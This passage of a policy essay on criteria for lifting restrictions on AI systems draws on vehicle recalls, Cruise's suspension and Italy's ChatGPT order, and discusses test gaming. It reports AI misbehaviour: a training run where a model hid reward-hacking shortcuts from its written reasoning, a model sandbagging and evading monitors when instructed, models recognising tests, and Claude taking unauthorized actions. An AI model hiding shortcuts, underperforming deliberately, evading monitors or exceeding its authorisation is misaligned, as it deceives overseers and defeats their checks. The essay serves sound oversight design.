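An effectiveness check is a follow-up contact to find out whether a consignee received the recall notice and acted on it. According to FindLaw's *Recall strategy*, each recall strategy must specify one of five levels of effectiveness checks.

| Level | Share of consignees that someone contacts |
|---|---|
| A | 100% |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, chosen case by case |
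| C | 10% |
| D | 2% |
| E | None |

A check at a given level is less likely to detect ignored notices when there are fewer consignees. Suppose a company supplied 500 pharmacies and 50 of them ignored the notice. A level C check would cover 50 pharmacies and would almost certainly find at least one that had ignored it. A level D check would cover ten and would find none about 35% of the time. If the company had supplied only 50 pharmacies and five had ignored the notice, a level C check would cover just five and would find none 58% of the time. A drafter who borrows this scale for AI should set a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage.

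According to the 2019 text on LegalFix, the company ordinarily checks the effectiveness of its own recall, and FDA helps where necessary. FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, part of an older procedures manual, says that a company may be unable to check a recall that extends to individual consumers.

The checks also measure whether people acted on the notice. That is enough when the action is destroying a contaminated product, but a consignee can promptly install a correction and still have a dangerous product.

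### Counting repaired vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, tracks recalls by counting repaired vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA with a plan for a free remedy, and writes to owners within 60 days. It then reports the number of vehicles repaired every quarter for eight quarters, then once a year for three years. The copy of the reporting rule on FindLaw gives six quarters instead of eight, so anyone relying on either figure should check which text is in force.

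The completion rate is the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found sound, divided by the number recalled. NHTSA first subtracts from the number recalled any vehicles that the manufacturer reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or unavailable for another legitimate reason. If a manufacturer repairs 600 of 1,000 recalled cars, its rate is 60%. If it also reports 200 of the others as unavailable, the rate rises to 75% without another repair. NHTSA says it cannot independently verify the repairs or the subtractions, so the rate depends on the accuracy of the manufacturer's reports.

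By the fifth quarter, the major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the light vehicles they recalled from 2010 to 2022. The rate ranged from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), which covers all vehicle types, gives averages of 61.5% for 2021 recalls, 67.0% for 2023 and 73.4% for 2024. Manufacturers repaired roughly 80% of vehicles when they offered a remedy within 60 days, but roughly 50% when owners had to wait more than a year.

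The method of averaging can also determine whether a criterion is met. Fiat Chrysler repaired all of about 700 vehicles in one recall and 86% of about 3,000 in another. The simple average of the two rates is 93%, but the company repaired only 89% of the vehicles across both recalls. If a criterion required an average of 90% without specifying the method, each side could choose the average that suited it.

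NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* notes that vehicle recalls do not "end" or "expire", and owners can still have their cars repaired after the manufacturer's reports stop. The duty to report ends on a set date, whether the manufacturer has repaired 95% of the vehicles or 15%. NHTSA can meanwhile open a "recall query", an investigation into whether the remedy works.

Software updates have nearly removed the problem of reaching owners. Tesla makes many repairs over the internet, and its completion rates for these are far higher than for a repair that needs new parts. The figures below come from Tesla's filings for the Autopilot recall (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)), a recall for software that failed to detect an open bonnet (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026)), and a recall for air bags that could tear (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967*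 (2026)).

| Tesla recall | Vehicles | Repaired | Rate | Quarters reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | 2,031,220 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 8 |
| Open bonnet not detected | 1,849,638 | 1,836,632 | 99.3% | 8 |
| Air bag may tear | 487 | 365 | 74.9% | 6 |

As the rate approaches 100%, it becomes less informative, because the remaining uncertainty is almost entirely about whether the repair works.

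### Tesla's Autopilot update

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a suitable distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA investigated for more than two years whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. Reuters' *Tesla recalling 2 million US vehicles over Autopilot safeguards* (2023) quotes Tesla's admission that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Electrek (2024) reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings.

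The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, and makes an accidental turn of the wheel switch off cruise control as well as steering
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver starts Autopilot
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks
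- larger and higher warnings on the screen in two models

By the end of March 2024, 89.7% of the cars had the update. When NHTSA closed its original investigation in April because of the recall, it also opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) dates the query to 25 April and cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

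When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could switch it on or off while the car was moving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation. It had also released updates for related types of crash without including them in the recall.

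Two million cars will have some crashes even with an excellent remedy, so twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed. The useful comparison is crashes per mile before and after the update. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the distance driven with Autopilot on, separated by whether cars had the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted the percentage of crashes that parts of the update would prevent. NHTSA could usefully have required both the mileage data and a prediction before closing the first investigation. Without a predicted effect on record, NHTSA had no benchmark that the update could fail to meet.

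Tesla had to answer some of NHTSA's questions by 1 July 2024. That August, NHTSA gave it more time to answer others (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). The query appears to still be open in December 2026, with no published closing report. Meanwhile, Tesla has installed the update in almost every car, and drivers have been able to use Autopilot throughout.

Perhaps no update of this kind could fully work. The researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers tend to stop paying attention once a system steers for them, and can face the road with their minds elsewhere. If Cummings is right, the fault lies partly in how people respond to automation, and better warnings can reduce it but not eliminate it. An update that reached 98.8% of cars and prevented a fifth of the crashes in those cars would avert about 20% of the total. A workshop repair that reached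 only 75% of cars but prevented nine tenths of their crashes would avert about two thirds.

NHTSA has closed two other Tesla cases on stronger evidence. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency ended one of them, an analysis of about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering assistance, after Tesla corrected the fault with a software recall. The fault was in an identifiable system, so engineers could test whether the correction worked.

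In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) says the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had updated the software in early 2022. According to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), reports fell from 300 when the investigation began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. A fall that large is better evidence of a successful repair than the number of cars that received the update, although owners may have grown tired of reporting the problem.

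### Cruise and the conditions nobody published

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. KQED reports that the department acted because of safety concerns and Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision.

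California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* said there was "no set time" for a suspension. The department had given Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement, but the statement did not list them. The department would approve the application only once Cruise had fulfilled the requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. This corrected a known fault within about five weeks, but the suspension continued. That may have been reasonable, because FI Magazine reports that the grounds for suspension also included misrepresenting safety information, which a software update can't fix. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the suspension continued because of the cars' performance, the company's candour or a general loss of trust. General Motors stopped funding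 the robotaxi business in December 2024, with the driverless permits still suspended, so the public never learned what the department would have accepted.

When conditions are unpublished, a regulator can quietly drop one under pressure or add one that the company did not expect. Only people who know the original list can object, and the company has little reason to object when a condition is dropped.

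A regulator may have good reasons to keep some details private, such as to protect trade secrets or an unfinished investigation. With AI, another reason is that a full description of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. The regulator can still publish what kind of test the developer has to pass, the pass mark and who will run the test, and show the sensitive details only to the testers.

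### Italy's published list for ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, had not properly informed people, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Ten days before the order, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

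A second order, published and dated 11 April, set out what OpenAI had to do. The authority would lift the restriction if OpenAI completed the main measures by 30 April.

| Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data, including for training | 30 April |
| Stop relying on users' contracts as the legal basis for training, and use consent or "legitimate interest" instead | 30 April |
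| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April |
| Let people have false information about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April |
| Ask users in Italy to declare their age | When the service resumed |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for verifying users' ages | 31 May |
| Put age verification into operation | 30 September |

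OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. The authority welcomed the changes and reminded the company of the measures still to come.

Anyone with a browser could check most of these conditions, for example by opening the site to see whether the notice and the objection form existed. The authority also set separate deadlines for the measures, so the service did not have to stay offline for months while OpenAI developed age verification. But this meant the authority gave up its strongest means of pressure before the hardest measure was in place.

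The list was weaker on results. A child could pass the age check by giving a false date of birth. OpenAI said that it could not yet correct false statements by the model and offered erasure instead, as the order allowed. ChatGPT could still invent facts about people who had never asked for erasure. Publishing a clear notice mostly fixed the failure to inform people, but the erasure form gave people a remedy only after a false statement had been made and did little to make such statements rarer.

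Completing the list also did not settle whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The authority continued its investigation and concluded in late 2024 that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, a finding OpenAI contested. A drafter should state whether meeting an exit criterion only ends the restriction or also closes the case, since a company may otherwise assume that it does both.

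### Which AI restrictions can end with a repair

A repair-based exit suits an AI restriction when the danger comes from a known fault that testers can reproduce at will. For example, engineers could find the bug that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles, fix it and check that the leak no longer occurred under the same conditions. A risk threshold would have added little except delay. The US export controls of June 2026 also ended after a repair, but a drafter can't assume that every fault in an AI system is as easy to locate as a bug in ordinary code.

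An invented clause for a located fault might read:

> The suspension ends when an independent laboratory has used the steps in Annex A to reproduce the fault in the suspended version, has failed to reproduce it in the repaired version with those steps or any of 200 variations the developer has not seen, and has confirmed that every server open to the public runs the repaired version. The laboratory publishes its result within 14 days of receiving the repaired version. The developer reports any recurrence for a year, and a confirmed recurrence restores the suspension.

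The laboratory reproduces the fault first to show that its test can detect it. Otherwise, it might pass a repair only because the test was too weak to provoke the fault in any version. The unseen variations matter because a developer can train a model to refuse one exact request while it still answers a reworded one. The year of reporting is meant to catch any later update that undoes the repair.

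Retraining that successfully removes one behaviour from a model may alter others, because they depend on the same weights. The laboratory should also rerun the tests that the suspended version passed.

A repair-based exit does not suit a restriction imposed because of an open-ended ability, such as helping novices make biological weapons. That ability is not a defect in one component, and the same knowledge may be useful to legitimate researchers. Developers can block particular ways of reaching it, but they cannot tell from the number they have blocked how many remain. A developer could fix all 30 known jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who finds another. The exit criterion therefore has to be a tested limit, as in drug regulation, on how often the safeguards fail under attack. Repairs would help the developer prepare for that test.

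Many restrictions will involve both kinds of danger. For example, a regulator might suspend a model after someone publishes a jailbreak that gets it to help with weapons. Fixing the jailbreak removes the trigger for the suspension, and the developer will then ask the regulator to lift it. Whether the regulator should agree depends on what the jailbreak revealed. If the filter had been switched off by mistake, turning it back on may be enough. If the filter was working as designed and an amateur defeated it in an afternoon, the regulator has learned that the whole class of safeguards is weak and should require a new test of all of them.

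The repair must also reach every copy of the model. Vehicle regulators know how many cars a recall covers, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can confirm that every copy has been repaired.

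## Keeping the test valid when passing it is worth a great deal

When no repair can remove the danger, lifting the restriction depends on a test result, and publishing the pass mark changes how developers behave. They can train the model on material that resembles the test, choose favorable settings, and report the best of several results. Finke expects this of any company with money at stake, but none of it requires dishonesty. An engineer whose job is to get a failure rate below 1% will naturally work on the attacks the test includes.

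The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual wording, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### How a measure comes apart from its target

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates four ways this can happen, and they need different remedies.

The simplest way for a dangerous model to pass is by luck. Under the earlier rule, which allowed two failures in 100 attacks, such a model had about a 12% chance of passing. If the developer builds ten equally dangerous versions and submits them all, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. Running more attacks per test and limiting retries removes most of this problem.

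A measure can also track its target over the usual range but stop tracking it at the extreme. Raising a filter's block rate from 50% to 90% probably stops many real attackers. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. Any further gain on that test would reveal almost nothing about attackers who use methods outside it, so a harder test is needed.

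Sometimes a developer changes a model's test score without changing the property the score is meant to measure, much as a drug can lower blood sugar without protecting the heart. Sometimes a person exploits this gap on purpose, for instance by training a model on leaked questions. Adding test items would not help in either case, because the model would score well on those too.

### Google's penalty for shortcuts

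Google accidentally produced a clear example of a measure improving while the behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words related to such shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts appeared 26% more often in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

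An overseer who counted mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Some proposals, such as Pachocki's, would end a restriction once developers can monitor their models well enough. If the monitor reads the model's reasoning, the criterion has to forbid training against that reasoning. A promise not to do so is not enough, because developers can do it by accident, as Google did. The testers would need to see training records, which developers tend to treat as trade secrets.

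### A benchmark that aged in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The benchmark does not measure danger, but it shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives two of the early scores, 0.43% and 0.18%. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

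That score came from an adapted setup that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
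|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A threshold that names only the benchmark and a percentage is not checkable. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on which of two setups the testers used and how much reasoning they allowed. In March, a regulator might have picked 50% as a warning level that seemed far off, but Astra passed it in September on both setups. If the regulator had picked 80%, Astra would have passed on one setup and fallen short on the other.

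The published part of the benchmark became outdated even faster. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 public levels by August. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Once good notes on a published safety test were in circulation, anyone could use them to get a model a high score in the same way.

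The results also illustrate selective reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the 99.9% score. Press coverage compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The Next Web points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI also changed five scores in the announcement after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. A more innocent explanation comes from Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who says that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies explain any change to a published figure. A drafter could go further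 and require the developer to register its test setup in advance and hand over every run, including abandoned ones.

### OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test items or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. The risk is high for tests that use known software flaws, since security researchers publish detailed accounts of these flaws.

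ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on it and that the company was concerned about contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. These flaws had become public more recently, and the new test's name dates it to June–August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have remembered these from a published account, so contamination does not explain its ability, though it may have inflated the original score.

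In this case, the likely error was on the safe side. A contaminated test of a dangerous ability makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the risk is a needless restriction. But if the developer has trained its model to refuse the specific attacks used in a test of safeguards, the safeguards look stronger than they are, and the regulator may lift a restriction too early. Testers with a limited budget for new items should therefore spend it on the safeguard tests.

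The replacement has 20 items, each worth five percentage points, so a few lucky results can change the score a lot. Outsiders can't run it, because it is internal to OpenAI. It will also become outdated, since published accounts of the summer's flaws will probably be in the training data of later models. OpenAI will have to build another set for each generation of models.

### Why "no dangerous ability was found" is a weak result

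Some exit criteria allow release if testers fail to find a dangerous ability, such as the ability to build a weapon. Developers want high scores when they launch a product, but under these criteria they want low ones, and the easiest way to get a low score is to test the model badly.

Testers can do this without meaning to, by failing to draw out an ability that the model has (under-elicitation). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With both settings on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Any customer could use these settings, so an attacker could have used them while the official score still suggested that the model was weak.

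ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, accepted such settings as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out setups built specifically to solve the benchmark. That rule is sensible for comparing products but too strict for testing dangerous abilities, because a criminal may build whatever tools the job requires.

The budget also matters, because a test with a spending cap measures what a model can do for that amount of money. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, yet its published Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. If the feared attacker is a state, a test capped at $10,000 provides very little evidence of what that attacker could do with the model.

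Better testers reduce this problem but can't be sure they have eliminated it. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of the sabotage abilities it had tested.

A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, including by underperforming in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that the model usually behaves this way, but an exit criterion based on inability needs to rule out undetected underperformance.

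A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. It may have learned during training that certain kinds of task come with a grader, which doesn't require it to be hiding anything. OpenAI measures how often its models reason in writing about how someone will grade or monitor them, and in September it revised its system card to stress that the count includes only written cases. Google's training run shows that a model can stop writing about a behaviour without giving it up, so a low count may be only weak evidence that a model isn't considering how it will be graded.

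In the same revision, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The developers now treat these problems as a standard part of testing. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test detects the ability when it is present. Suppose testers examine 200 models, 100 of which have a dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If it detects 70% of the dangerous models, 130 models get a clean result, and 30 of those (23%) are dangerous. If it detects 95%, only 5 of the 105 models with a clean result (about 5%) are dangerous. Most reports of clean results omit the detection rate, so readers can't tell which case applies.

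### Countermeasures and their costs

**A demonstration that the test can detect the danger** supplies the missing detection rate. One team trains several models to have the dangerous ability and hide it, then mixes them with harmless models. The testers must then find them without being told which are which. For a test of safeguards, the team can secretly disable one layer of protection and see whether the attackers notice.

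The method requires deliberately creating and guarding a dangerous model. Concealment trained into a model may also be cruder than concealment that arises by itself, in which case the measured detection rate will be too high. Even so, a test that misses most of the planted cases should not count as evidence for release.

**Held-back test items** make it harder to train for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports top scores only on unpublished tasks. It still has to send those tasks to developers' servers to test their models, so it requires developers not to retain the data, and admits that some tasks may leak anyway. It also compares results on public and private tasks, since a change in the usual gap between them can reveal a leak. Writing and calibrating new tasks is expensive, and each use of a private set exposes it slightly more.

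Testers can keep some attacking models out of training, just as they keep test questions out. OpenAI produced half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. A high score on those prompts is better evidence than a high score against familiar attacks, although OpenAI controlled both attacking models.

OpenAI also notes that its older models did worse on these prompts partly because the attackers had written them to defeat those models. This is a problem for any criterion that compares new protections with old ones, such as Anthropic's promise to match its first classifiers. If testers reuse attacks they developed against the old filter, the new one may score better only because nobody has yet tried to break it. Testers need to spend the same effort attacking both.

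Independent testers have less reason than developers do to choose flattering conditions. ARC Prize published Astra's lower score beside its higher one on launch day, though OpenAI had little commercial reason to do the same. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. An outside academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result.

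But outsiders usually know the model less well than its developer does, and the July episode shows how far they can underestimate it. OpenAI volunteered the better settings because it wanted a higher score, whereas a developer seeking release from a restriction would have reason not to disclose such settings. The criterion should therefore require the developer to disclose the best settings and tools it knows of, and void the result if it is found to have withheld any.

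Several different kinds of test are harder to game than one. If two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models will get past both. But two monitors that read the same written reasoning may miss the same models, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A drafter could combine an attack test, an examination of the model's internal workings and a search of its training records, since a single trick is unlikely to defeat all three.

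Each added test also makes it more likely that an acceptable model will stay restricted. If each of three tests wrongly fails 10% of acceptable models, and the errors are unrelated, requiring a model to pass all three will keep about 27% of acceptable models restricted. The drafter can compensate by loosening the individual thresholds, or accept the extra delay where the feared harm is grave.

**Expiry dates for benchmarks** stop a developer from passing a test that no longer distinguishes good safeguards from bad ones. OpenAI has retired two of its tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score close to the maximum. ARC Prize aims to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year, and Faisal reports that it plans the next for early 2027. A year would have been too long for ARC-AGI-3, on which scores went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months.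 An expiry rule therefore needs an event as well as a date:

> Test set A may not support a release after 12 months, after any publicly available model scores above 90% on it, or after a confirmed leak of more than 5% of its items, whichever comes first. The testing body must have a replacement ready within 60 days.

The 90% limit suits a test of ability. On a test of safeguards, a very high score is the goal, so testers could instead retire the set of attacks when their newest attacks succeed much more often than those in the set. Without the 60-day duty, a restriction could stay in force simply because the test had expired and no valid one existed.

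Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare results over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones, because the questions and graders have changed. Testers can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models, but they then have to do the work twice.

### Are secret tests checkable?

The strongest countermeasures involve some secrecy, which seems to conflict with making a criterion checkable, since both sides need to see the evidence. A regulator with secret questions could make them easier for a company it favoured or harder for one it wanted to punish. The critics who objected that outsiders could not run xAI's internal test would have the same complaint about a secret government test.

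The items need to be hidden only from the developer, and usually only until the test is over. Everything else can be public from the start, including worked examples, the scoring rules, the setup and the number of attempts. ARC Prize publishes its testing software, and its ARC-AGI-3 results include replays of what the model did. Before the test, the testing body can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. When it retires the set, it can release the items so that critics can check them against the fingerprint and review the marking.

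Some test items can never be published. A good set of questions about making a biological weapon, for example, would help someone make one. For such items, the developer and its critics could each nominate an expert with security clearance to inspect the items and graded answers after the test and publish a signed verdict. Those experts could check the result as the definition requires, but everyone else would have to trust them. A developer whose expert had seen the questions would also need a new set for its next attempt.

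## Naming who decides, by when, and how the criteria may change

Even with a sound test, someone has to submit the evidence and someone has to rule on it before a restriction can end. The criterion has to name both and say what happens if neither acts. Each of these choices makes one of the two errors more likely, even if the test and the pass mark stay the same.

| Choice | Wrongful release is likelier if | Wrongful retention is likelier if |
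|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The regulator must show danger | The developer must show safety |
| Tester | The developer tests its own model | Outsiders lack the access to finish the tests |
| Decider | The decider profits from release | The decider takes the blame for accidents but not for delay |
| Veto | Any one of several bodies can approve | Any one of them can block |
| Deadline | It is too short to examine the evidence | There is none |
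| Default | The restriction lapses | The restriction continues |
| Stages | The first stage needs little evidence | Later stages have no criterion of their own |
| Reimposing | It needs a full new proceeding | Any incident is enough |

### Who proves, who tests and who decides

The European Commission's February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle leaves the burden of proof to be settled case by case. Where a law requires approval before sale, as for drugs and pesticides, the producer already carries the burden. For other products, the Commission let authorities place it on the producer but did not make that a general rule. It did ask that precautionary measures assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Drafters of AI restrictions should copy that requirement, because a restriction can last for years while the regulator and the developer each wait for the other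 to pay for that evidence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it couldn't show that its safeguards met the required standard, it would restrict deployment and further training. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" in both cases, and a burden of proof does little to constrain a company that also judges whether it has met that burden.

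Under that version, the two officers had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, about a decision to deploy before going ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has them share decisions promptly after approving a risk report. The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for proceeding rests largely on the risk being small compared with that of rival models.

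Outside testers need the right to publish what they find. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes "embedded evaluators" with access like that of employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators should miss fewer dangerous abilities than visiting testers would, but after months of working beside a developer's staff, they may come to share the staff's assumptions.

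Suppose two bodies review each model, and each independently approves 15% of dangerous models and rejects 10% of acceptable ones. If each has a veto, so that both must approve, about 2% of dangerous models get through and 19% of acceptable ones stay restricted. If either can approve alone, the figures are about 28% and 1%. As with combined tests, the second approval adds less protection if both bodies rely on the same evidence.

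### Deadlines and defaults

Since 1995, international trade law has required governments to revisit precautionary measures. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, lets a government restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". Drug law instead places the duty to find evidence on the company that wants to sell the drug.

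The leading ruling concerned Japan, which required pest treatments to be tested separately on each variety of certain imported fruits, in case a treatment that worked on one variety failed on another. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that Japan had waited too long to review the rule, although the duty to review it was only about four years old. It held that a reasonable period for review depends on the circumstances, including how hard the information is to obtain and what kind of measure it is, and the information in this case was fairly easy to collect.

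A WTO panel considered a related phrase, "undue delay", in a 2006 case about the European Union's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003. The panel accepted that regulators may be cautious, but held that limited or changing science did not in itself justify delaying a decision. A regulator can refuse, or approve with conditions, based on the evidence it has.

These rulings help a drafter choose a deadline, but "a reasonable period" is a poor deadline to write into a criterion. The Appellate Body gave no number of months, so a government learns whether its review was late only after years of litigation. The Commission's communication is even looser. It sets no date and allows a measure to stay as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. That makes wrongful retention more likely, because data on a new technology can remain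 inconclusive indefinitely.

A drafter can use the Appellate Body's two factors to set review dates. A safeguard test that takes six weeks might justify a review every four months, and a laboratory trial of novices a review every year. Unlike an expiry date, a missed review date does not end the restriction unless the text provides for that.

The default matters most when regulators are overworked. Suppose an agency misses its deadline on 20 of 100 applications, and six of those 20 are for dangerous models. If the restrictions lapse, the six dangerous models are released without a decision. If the restrictions continue, the 14 acceptable models stay restricted. Continuing is the better default when the potential harm is grave, but it gives the agency little reason to hurry. A third option is to pass the application to a named second body, which has 30 days to decide on the same evidence.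 The clinical hold has a time limit for the agency's answer but no such fallback.

Companies can automate a default when a decision is needed within minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams to worrying model activity and automatically pause the work if the teams can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. This default favours keeping the restriction, which does little harm if staff can restart the work soon afterwards.

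### Releasing in stages and reimposing

Staging limits how much harm a wrongful release can do, because fewer people have access when the mistake is discovered. It also lets a developer resume low-risk work while the hard cases stay on hold. Anthropic paused some training on its unreleased models after three security incidents that it disclosed in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had resumed most of this work by September, but some high-risk training environments stayed paused pending a manual review or updated monitoring tools.

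A restriction left "pending review" can stay in place for a long time, because few people press for a decision on the rest of the work once most of it has resumed. Each stage of lifting the restriction therefore needs its own test, deadline and default outcome. The first stage also needs a stated end, or a trial release to 5,000 customers can become permanent without the evidence that a full release would have required.

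It should be possible to reimpose a restriction quickly, but the restriction should expire soon unless somebody confirms it. A single official might restore a restriction for 14 days on a credible report that the safeguards had failed, after which it would lapse unless a panel confirmed it. This makes it more likely that a system is restricted briefly without good reason, but less likely that an unsafe system stays unrestricted for long. A scheduled check catches failures that nobody reports. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to reapprove its higher-level safeguards at least once a year.

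### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

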